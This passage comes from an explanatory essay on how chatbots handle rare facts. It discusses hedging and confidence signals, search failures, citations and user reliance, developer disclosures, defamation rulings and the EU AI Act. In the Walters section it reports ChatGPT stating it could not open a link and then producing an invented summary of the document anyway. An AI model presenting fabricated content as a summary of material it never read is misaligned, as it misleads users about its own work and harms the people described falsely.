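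Duan and colleagues address this by making a separate dictionary for each model. They collect many hedged answers, give every phrase a number, and adjust the numbers until they best predict which answers are right. If an answer contains several hedges, they take the average. The number for a rare phrase also depends on those for similar phrases, so "faint chance" can't get an extreme value just because two answers that used it happened to be right. A developer could use such a dictionary to replace the model's phrases with ones that convey the right degree of confidence to readers. Ordinary users don't have a dictionary, and they might need to learn new meanings each time they changed chatbots.

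Percentages are less vague than words like "possible", but they can also confuse users. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young Americans about confidence scores, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident model must have already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

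Uncertainty signals also fail because models often give wrong answers with high confidence. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that resembled the right one, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty barely changed. A model often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over several similar ones. If a model put most of its probability on a Seattle station for *To Serve and Protect* in the same way, users would see no hedge.

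A missing hedge can mislead people by making an answer seem safe. In the puzzle version that used the model's own uncertainty, participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when no hedges were shown. That increase is small and may be due to chance. With the researchers' well-placed hedges, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because the hedges made people more careful in general.

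Users may also treat a signal as a replacement for checking. There is some evidence of this in the medical experiment and in Do and Geyer's biographies, where 37% of people opened Wikipedia when errors were highlighted and 58% did when they weren't, although that difference was not significant. Users can't see whether a signal marks every error, which would make most checking unnecessary, or misses many, which makes checking more important.

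Even an accurate signal of uncertainty may not help if people lack the same knowledge the model lacks. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which confidence scores made people rely on an AI more selectively but didn't improve their decisions. The participants also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so their own judgements were poor when they rejected its advice. This is a serious problem for rare topics, because a person who learns that "KVOS-TV" is only a guess still doesn't know the right station and has to accept the guess, decline to answer or look it up.

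### What an honest hedge can still do

A hedge can improve a decision when the user can do something other than guess. The model in the earlier example would get 45 of 100 rare questions right if it answered them all, but it declined 67. If it gave hedged answers to those 67 instead, 23 would be right, compared with 22 of the 33 answers it gave without a hedge.

The table shows the total points for a user who gains 1 point for each right answer and skips any question where they don't follow the model.

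| Points lost for a wrong answer | Follow every answer | Follow only answers without a hedge | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +45 | +22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +17.5 | +16.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | +11 | 0 |
| 3 | −120 | −11 | 0 |

As before, following every answer no longer helps the user once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points. Following only the unhedged answers helps until a wrong answer loses 2 points. At 3 points, even unhedged answers are too risky, and the user should check or decline. The hedges are far from perfect, but they make the model useful at penalties where following every answer would do harm.

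The top row shows why a hedge can be better than a refusal. A pub quiz contestant should write down the hedged guesses too, because if the model declined those 67 questions, the contestant would get 22 right instead of 45. Yona and colleagues claim that honest hedges have this advantage over refusals, since they keep useful guesses available.

Experiments support only part of this argument. In the puzzle, well-placed hedges led people to accept fewer wrong moves, and they still accepted most of the right ones. Marvin's players learned to use his wording well when it matched his accuracy. But almost nobody relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" when they could look up the answer later without penalty. If people reject every hedged answer even when they can't look it up, a hedge will have the same effect as a refusal. None of these experiments tested whether people would accept a doubtful guess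 in a quiz but reject an equally doubtful one about a medicine.

The same calculation helps explain why uncertainty signals often leave accuracy unchanged. If an experiment requires an answer to every question and participants can't check, a hedge helps only when their own guess is more likely to be right than the model's answer. In this example, 34% of the hedged answers are right, so a user who would get 30% right alone should still follow them, and the hedge wouldn't change their answers even if they understood it perfectly.

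Hedges may be most useful for choosing which answers to check when the user can't check them all. If the user in this example could check only 20 of the 100 answers, they would catch about 11 errors by choosing at random and about 13 by choosing from the hedged ones. The gain is modest because errors are so common here. A good signal can save much more effort in a long answer with many sound statements and a few doubtful ones, as Mei and colleagues found.

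A hedged guess can also make checking easier. Someone who reads "It may have been KVOS-TV, but I'm not certain" can search for the series and the station together, while someone who gets a refusal can search only for the series. A vague answer such as "a station in Washington State, near the Canadian border" would help too. Even a wrong guess might lead them to a page with the right answer, if such a page exists and they look for it.

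## Do sources and web search remove the problem?

Many chatbots can look facts up instead of relying on what they stored in training. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system finds web documents that match the user's question, adds them to the question and asks the model to answer from them.

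With web search, a model that never learned that *To Serve and Protect* debuted on KVOS-TV could still answer correctly, but only if it runs a search, a page that correctly states the fact exists, the search finds that page, and the model reads it correctly.

Small weaknesses at each step add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time once the earlier ones have, the whole process succeeds about 95% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds only 59% of the time. That is still better than the 45% of rare questions that the model in the earlier examples got right from memory, but it leaves many failures. (The model might get some of those right from memory instead.)

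### Why each step is harder with rare facts

The first step depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues propose as the trigger for a search. A model that confidently recalls a Seattle station may never search for another. A developer could make the model search every time, but that would slow its responses to the many questions it can answer from memory.

Some facts are not on the web. The tail, as Badhe and colleagues describe it, includes practical knowledge that people seldom write down and old craft techniques that survive in handwritten manuscripts. Scholars now use language models to help transcribe such manuscripts, but the models sometimes insert archaic letters from the wrong period, so a search could find the right page and still retrieve a faulty text.

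Like language models, search tools can fail on rare subjects. A *dense retriever* converts the question and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), dense retrievers work mainly for subjects that were common in their training data. On simple questions about particular people, places and things, they did much worse than BM25, an older method that matches words. One reason, according to *RPDR* (2026), is that many rare names differ only slightly from one another, and a dense retriever that has hardly ever seen a name may match only a common word in it, such as "John". Matching words has problems too, since a search for "to serve and protect" would probably find many pages about police mottos.

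Even if the search finds relevant pages, they may contradict each other or be wrong. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5 with tools got at most 43.2% right, and more reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers chose questions that earlier models almost always got wrong, and GPT-5 has since had several successors, so the figure is a poor guide to how often bad search results mislead current models. The questions were also not specifically about rare facts, but on a rare subject a model has fewer other pages to check against the first one it finds.

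Finally, the model has to interpret what it finds. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), small models used a search tool to match names in texts in several languages to the right Wikipedia entries. On average, models trained to reason made one or two searches per name, and models without that training made three to five. The models that searched more were more likely to find the right entry but less accurate, because they hardly analysed their results before searching again. A reasoning model did about as well overall as a larger model that did not reason, and 5 to 7% better on rare subjects.

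The police series shows how a model could misread a correct page. More than one broadcaster carried the series, and a half-hour version reportedly ran in 80 American markets under the title *Mounties: True Stories of the Royal Canadian Police*. A model could easily find a station that showed the series and wrongly report that it debuted there.

### How much search helps

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) provides the most useful figures on rare subjects because it tests models both with and without search. Its search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. About half of the questions ask for a fact about a rare subject but replace the subject's name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon, so the model must identify the subject before it can look up the fact. The test excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, could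 answer without searching.

The memory test uses different questions. They reflect what many people ask, but the researchers favoured less common topics and kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong. Wikipedia contains every answer. The table shows shares of all questions, and the remainder are those the model did not answer. The last column shows how often a definite answer would mislead a user.

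| Model | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with search | Wrong, with search | Wrong among answers given, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29% | 40% | 70% | 8% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% | 27% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the fewest correct answers from memory but also the fewest wrong ones with search. A model that can search well doesn't need to have stored much. But even with web search, the best of these models were wrong in at least one in ten of the answers they gave.

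The two tests use different questions, so the table doesn't show how much search improved any one answer. The only direct comparison is for older models. While building the questions about rare subjects, the researchers tried them on the Gemini models of the time, which got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The search test has no separate scores by rarity, so its error rate on the rarest subjects could be higher than the rate in the table. All these models have successors, which probably do better.

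*WildSEEK* (2026) compares newer models on the same questions with search turned on and off. On factual questions with short answers, turning search on raised the factuality score (at most 1) from 0.867 to 0.916 for Google's Gemini 3.1. The score rose only slightly for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 0.890 to 0.896, and fell from 0.878 to 0.852 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. The models already did well without search, so many of the facts were probably not very rare, and the high scores left little room for search to improve them.

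Answers that centred too much on the United States also became slightly more common with search. This matters for people who ask about places that English-language websites seldom discuss, because the web pages a model finds may have much the same gaps as its training text.

### Links that don't support the answer

A link can make an answer easier to check, but the answer may still be wrong. Sadeddine and colleagues describe three ways a citation can fail. A model may cite a page that only repeats another source, cite a real page for a claim it doesn't contain, or invent the source.

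Invented sources have already caused trouble with little-known court decisions, a kind of tail knowledge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for submitting decisions that an AI system had made up. Readers can catch a fictitious decision because nobody can find it. It may be harder to notice that a real page doesn't support the claim, because the link works and the page looks relevant.

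Liu, Zhang and Liang found in a 2023 audit that search engines built on language models often gave inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Those systems are now old, but the FACTS search test and SealQA can't show whether the problem has improved. Both grade the answer and not the citations, so a model could do well on them even if its links supported nothing it wrote.

### How explanations and sources affect reliance

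*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. Each of 308 American adults answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The questions came from books of surprising facts, and fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered each one correctly. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system named Theta before giving their own.

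Theta was wrong half the time, but participants were not told this. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Selective reliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points | 45% |
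| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points | 52% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Most of the uncertainty signals in the previous experiments did not have this effect.

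The benefit was modest, however. Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen facts that sound false. Sources raised accuracy from slightly below 50% to slightly above it, and people still followed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, their confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

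People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent). In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share less than half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned them, so part of the difference may come from the questions. A wrong answer about a television station could easily contain no contradiction.

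Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and just under 20% for those who had no links. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the difference may exaggerate the benefit of opening them. Even with a link open, people still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

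In written comments, 29 participants also said they had rejected answers without sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". This rule is reasonable when links are easy to find, but with a rare fact it could lead someone to reject a correct answer because nobody has put the evidence online.

Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of their attempts, and in nine of those the person's final answer agreed with it. Asking follow-up questions rarely changed people's answers, which stayed the same in 44 of the 47 attempts they repeated. Checking a source sometimes changed them. One participant accepted a wrong answer about doubling grains of rice on a Go board, then found from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

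### Bad links can increase trust

Two other experiments found that links can raise trust even when they don't support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from other participants' questions.

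People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Those who looked tended to trust the answer less. They may have looked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have started to doubt it when they saw an irrelevant address.

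Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links made people trust AI search answers more and be more willing to share them, by about the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including gun control, vaccines and inflation. Most of the topics were political or widely debated, so many participants probably had opinions already. Someone who doesn't know which station first showed a police series might depend on links even more.

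These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, whose links also made people more confident in wrong answers and more satisfied with the justification. But those links led to pages that usually contained the right answer, and some of the minority who opened them changed their minds. The other two experiments measured trust instead of reliance, and their bad links gave no useful information to anyone who opened them. The mere presence of a link seems to raise trust, but whether it corrects an error depends on what the page contains and whether the user reads it.

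For rare facts, sources help most when a good page exists and the user opens it, because even someone who has never heard of the series can check whether the page names KVOS-TV. If the page is missing or irrelevant, the user may become more confident without gaining any evidence. Liao and Sundar's verification button also helps only if there is evidence to find.

### What users do in real conversations

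Experiments control what people see and often limit where they can look. To study ordinary use, Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from one collection of publicly shared chats and another of chats whose users had agreed to share them. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority with phrases such as "research shows" or "according to experts", but only 1.33% included an explicit web address. The correlation between the two was 0.03, which implies that only about 2% of the answers that appealed to authority also included an address. A user who reads "according to the broadcaster's official history" without a link has a reason to feel reassured but no page to check the claim against.

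Both figures are uncertain because the program that detected appeals to authority only looked for certain word patterns. A small audit suggested that about a third of the answers it flagged did not contain one. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 21%, and the number of appeals to authority for every web address from 24 to 16. The program may also have missed some appeals, and nobody measured how many.

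The records probably understate the share of answers with links because they don't preserve everything users saw. Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, usually shows its sources, and Kim and colleagues got five to ten with each answer. Yet only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers in the records contain a written web address. Some records keep the sources separately, but many do not. The records had no source for about 40% of the Perplexity answers that appeared to refer to a citation.

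Users visibly questioned the answers more often than one might expect from the low click rates in the experiments. In 28.7% of the qualifying pairs, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"). This questioning was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help and information seeking than in writing.

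Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it included a link. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 1.7 times as high for answers with links, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 1.9 times as high. The links may not have caused this difference, because chatbots may give more links when the subject is disputed or when the user has already asked for evidence.

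Asking the chatbot a question such as "Are you sure?" is also different from checking a source, because the question goes back to the system that gave the answer. If the model has firmly stored the wrong station, it may repeat it. Asking "What is your source?" could be more useful, provided the chatbot then finds a page that supports the claim.

The records don't show whether the answers were right, so they can't reveal how often users accepted errors or rejected correct answers. A language model classified the users' replies. A person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and about 90% of the labels seemed right. The review didn't cover replies with other labels, so the model may have missed some checks and challenges. The researchers also didn't sort the questions by rarity.

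The biggest gap is that the records don't show what users do outside the conversation, including whether they click on sources or search independently. "Accepting" an answer means only that the user carried on without visibly questioning it, so someone who looks up the history of KVOS-TV on another site before sending the next message is recorded the same way as someone who immediately believes the chatbot. The study also leaves out any answer the user doesn't reply to.

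## What do developers tell users now, and what would useful disclosure contain?

Most chatbots display a general warning. In May 2023, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT displayed a warning directly below its text box that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". By 2025 OpenAI had shortened this to "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and Google and Anthropic showed similar warnings. The newer wording is quicker to read but no longer gives any hint of which kinds of answers tend to be wrong.

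Developers publish much more than this in test results and in rules for how their models should behave. But someone who asks about *To Serve and Protect* would not learn from either that a model is more likely to make mistakes about an obscure television series.

### Test results and rules of behaviour

A *system card* is a report on a model's tests that its developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, without web search. The small model GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, so it would look slightly better if the card reported only accuracy, but it got 75% wrong and declined 1%.

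Readers can also calculate from the three figures that 54% of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong. This rate is an average over deliberately hard questions, so it doesn't show how the model does on rare subjects in particular.

When companies announce new models, they tend to stress accuracy. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give examples from OpenAI and Google, and argue that higher accuracy can encourage people to trust a model too much. If a model improves only on common questions, its average accuracy rises and users have more reason to trust it, but its answers on rare topics, such as local by-laws, are as unreliable as before. Badhe and colleagues report that the usual leaderboards rarely break down results by how often a subject appears in text, by dialect or by user group.

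Developers also write down what they want a model to do when it is unsure. In the first edition of its *Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

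OpenAI's ranking is sensible but doesn't settle whether a model should guess. A hedged guess ranks second best if it is right and second worst if it is wrong, with no answer ranked in between. Whether to guess therefore depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm an error would do, which is why Kalai and colleagues wanted test instructions to state a confidence threshold. A developer could also tell users its threshold.

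These documents describe aims, and models can fall well short of them, as GPT-5.5's many wrong guesses on AA-Omniscience show.

### What a warning on every answer can do

Experiments give little reason to think general warnings help much. In Liao and Sundar's study of a health assistant, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect did not lower trust on its own. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a standing disclaimer and two other measures against overreliance. They had 400 people answer difficult reasoning or estimation questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice. The measures reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires following correct advice.

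*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests using disclaimers as friction, like an extra click, to slow people down at important moments. That could help if the disclaimer appeared only at those moments. A disclaimer that is always on the screen doesn't particularly slow people down, and they probably stop noticing it.

Even users who take the standing notice seriously can't tell from it which answers to doubt, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5. In the earlier example, a user asked 2,000 questions and got 112 wrong answers. If the notice persuaded that user to check 250 answers at random, they would catch about 14 errors. If they knew even roughly which questions were about rare subjects, they would catch about 39 with the same number of checks.

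A general notice can still be useful. Some new users may not know that the system makes mistakes, and they can learn this from the notice. If errors do much more harm than correct answers do good, it may also help if users rely slightly less on every answer. But to direct attention to the risky answers, a notice has to distinguish between kinds of question.

### What fuller disclosure could contain

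Badhe and colleagues call for tests that report results separately by frequency, by how much a field depends on the facts, or by whose knowledge they represent. They also suggest that developers document the limits of a model's coverage and restrict its use accordingly. Some researchers already test this way. On BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, models did very well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

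A useful disclosure would give the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each kind of question. It would also give the error rate among answers without a hedge, because users are most likely to accept those. The short example below uses an invented assistant and invented figures.

*Assistant X, version 3: answers from memory, without web search. Tested in March on 500 questions per row.*

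| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts, in English | 94% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Well-known facts, in Swahili | 79% | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Little-known people and works, in English | 41% | 34% | 25% | 33% |
| Local rules, in English | 36% | 39% | 25% | 40% |
| Local rules, in Swahili | 25% | 45% | 30% | 60% |

*Known gaps: by-laws of small towns, regional broadcasting before 1995, anything after January. Assistant X should answer without a hedge only when it is at least 80% sure.*

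Someone who wanted to know which station first showed a 1993 police series could find that question listed among the card's known gaps and decide to look up the answer. The card also shows that the assistant misses its own target, since only 60% of its unhedged English answers about local rules are right. The figure for well-known facts is 98%, a difference that an average would hide.

The whole card is too much for most users. Ibrahim and colleagues question what 85% accuracy on MMLU, a standard test, could mean to an ordinary person, and recommend simpler summaries of a model's expected performance. For this card, the summary could be one sentence: "When this assistant sounds sure about a local rule, it is wrong four times in ten." The interface could show that sentence when somebody asks about a local rule, but it would then be a signal on a particular answer and would depend on the software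 recognising the question.

### Objections

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as rare. Badhe and colleagues point out that a fact that is rare on the web can be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law. Outsiders have only rough signs of rarity, such as visits to Wikipedia pages. Developers can measure it much better because they have the training text and can count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They may not want to reveal what is in that text, but they could still publish error rates for broad bands of frequency. Even inexact bands would be informative if the error rate was 2% in one and 40% in another.

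Developers can also divide the results only so finely. Three bands of rarity, 42 topics and ten languages make 1,260 combinations, and 500 questions for each would mean 630,000 questions. Experts would have to check many of them, and experts on rare subjects are hard to find. Even 500 questions per combination give imprecise results. In the row on local rules in English, the 40% error rate comes from about 200 unhedged answers, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish local rules from well-known facts, but not from little-known people. A developer would do better to publish a few rows where mistakes are common or harmful than a thousand unreliable ones.

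Figures also become outdated. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, so users can't assume that a new model will do at least as well as the old model's card reports. With web search, results can change even when the model does not. Badhe and colleagues note that a change to the contents of a search index immediately changes what the system can find. Developers could rerun the tests with every release and date the results. They would have to keep the questions secret, because published questions tend to end up in later training text, but this secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the results. Having an independent tester hold the questions would solve most of that problem.

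Another objection is that hardly anyone would read the card. I think this is true of users. In experiments, most people did not even open a link attached to the answer they were reading, so they are unlikely to look for a table on another page. But I think the objection matters less than it seems to, because other people could act on the figures on users' behalf.

### Who else could use the figures

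The obvious reader of such a card is a company that builds a service on somebody else's model. Suppose the company is building a chatbot for a town council's residents. It would learn from the invented card that Assistant X gives a wrong answer from memory to 39% of questions about local rules. It could then supply the by-laws as documents and have the chatbot refuse such questions when it finds no relevant passage. These steps could protect thousands of residents, even if only one employee reads the card.

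Hospitals, schools and law firms could use the figures to choose a system, and regulators could use them when deciding whether to approve one. Badhe and colleagues warn that if regulators rely on standard medical exams, they may approve systems that are unsafe for patients with rare diseases. Ibrahim and colleagues say that when many organisations buy the same system, a single gap can cause trouble in all of them at once. Librarians, teachers and journalists could pass on the short version to people who will never see the table.

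Developers might be the most important users of their own figures. A team that has to publish a 40% error rate has a reason to reduce it, for example by making the model search before it answers questions about local rules. Some other remedies have drawbacks. Training a model repeatedly on rare texts can help it remember them, but rare texts are also the ones a model is most likely to reproduce word for word, including any personal information they contain.

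### When the user or the business has to answer for an error

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when a model's statement is false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge held the lawyers who used the model's output responsible. Their client had sued the airline over an injury, and Ibrahim and colleagues recount that their brief included six court decisions the model had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

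The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers because they had a professional duty to check what they filed, and because they stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. OpenAI was not a party, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a developer could also be responsible.

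Most users have no such duty and no law library. A more typical user is the passenger who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts. As Li and colleagues describe, it wrongly told him that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him, rejecting its argument that he should have compared the chatbot's answer with another page of the same website. The airline knew its own fare rules and could easily have checked them, so the case is a weaker guide to how a court would treat a general chatbot's error about a forgotten television series.

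### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the weight of warnings

A developer's warnings mattered much more in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The law firm Loeb & Loeb describes the error in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Frederick Riehl, a journalist, pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the same document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway. That summary wrongly described the lawsuit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. In effect, ChatGPT had switched from summarising a document to giving a parametric answer about one it had never seen.

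Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on three grounds. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. It found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had acted with "actual malice", the stricter standard for public figures. And Walters admitted he had suffered no damage.

The court's first ground rested partly on OpenAI's general disclaimers. A commentary from the think tank AEI notes that the court also relied on ChatGPT's specific warnings that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He had the complaint and a press release, and within about 90 minutes he had established that the summary was false. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a standing notice would be enough for a reader who had received no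 specific warning and had nothing to compare the answer with. People who ask about rare facts are usually in that position.

The warnings also counted on the second ground, as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been. That is a fair point about negligence, but it also means that a warning may protect a developer legally whether or not it helps anyone.

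*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions against concluding much from such a weak case. It adds that lawsuits of this kind have little future if disclaimers really are enough to defeat a claim. It also notes that OpenAI, because of its size, more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

Other plaintiffs have stronger claims of harm. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a suit by LTL LED, a company that says customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI tool falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court without deciding who was right.

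### Two rulings from 2026

In July 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that Google's disclaimer was not enough to get a defamation claim dismissed. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of serious crimes and continued to do so after he wrote to the company's legal department. Google cited *Walters* and argued that, because of its warnings, no reasonable person would have relied on the statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) replied that the Georgia court decided *Walters* only after both sides had produced evidence. In Starbuck's case, there was not yet evidence of how prominent Google's disclaimer was, what it said, or whether the people who asked about him had seen it.

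The judge did not decide whether Google was liable, and for this ruling had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. But those questions about the disclaimer are worth asking about any warning. The judge also noted that a plaintiff in Delaware does not have to prove that a reader believed the false statement, so Riehl's disbelief might have mattered less there.

A court in Munich went further in May 2026, after a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a term Google's search box suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described fraudulent practices. It had mixed in information about other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers. Someone who knew nothing about these firms would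 have had no reason to suspect a mix-up.

In LG München I (2026), Google argued that users know not to trust AI overviews blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The overview was complete in itself and contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges also said that if everyone distrusted the overviews and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's standing notice, since a user who checked every answer would save little time by asking.

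The court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements, and largely granted an injunction against repeating the claims. This kind of injunction doesn't require fault, but Walters's defamation claim did, so the two courts were deciding somewhat different questions. According to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), Google plans to appeal.

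Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their systems generate, citing rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But the courts applied different laws, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may disagree.

All these defamation claims come from people or companies that were the subject of a false statement. Someone who acted on a wrong answer, such as a shopkeeper fined after following a by-law that didn't exist, would need a different kind of claim and would have to deal with terms of use that tell users to check answers.

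### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on accuracy apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the provider to give organisations using the system instructions that cover its limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for.

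These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act doesn't class a general chatbot as high-risk merely because it often gets questions about television history or garden waste wrong. Under the Act, the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but doesn't have to tell them how often the chatbot's answers are wrong. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specifically require providers to break down results by how rare the topic is. A provider might therefore report one average that hides the results on rare topics, which is close to what Li and colleagues fear from rules centred on accuracy.

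The Act also gives little help to people harmed by false answers. The Munich court classed Google as a provider under the Act but found that the Act gave the publishers only the right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to their rights under other laws. The publishers won under ordinary German law.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, come closer to the disclosure needed for rare facts. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. They must also publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary may show that a model learned from news sites and encyclopedias, but not how often, if at all, the name KVOS-TV appeared in that text.
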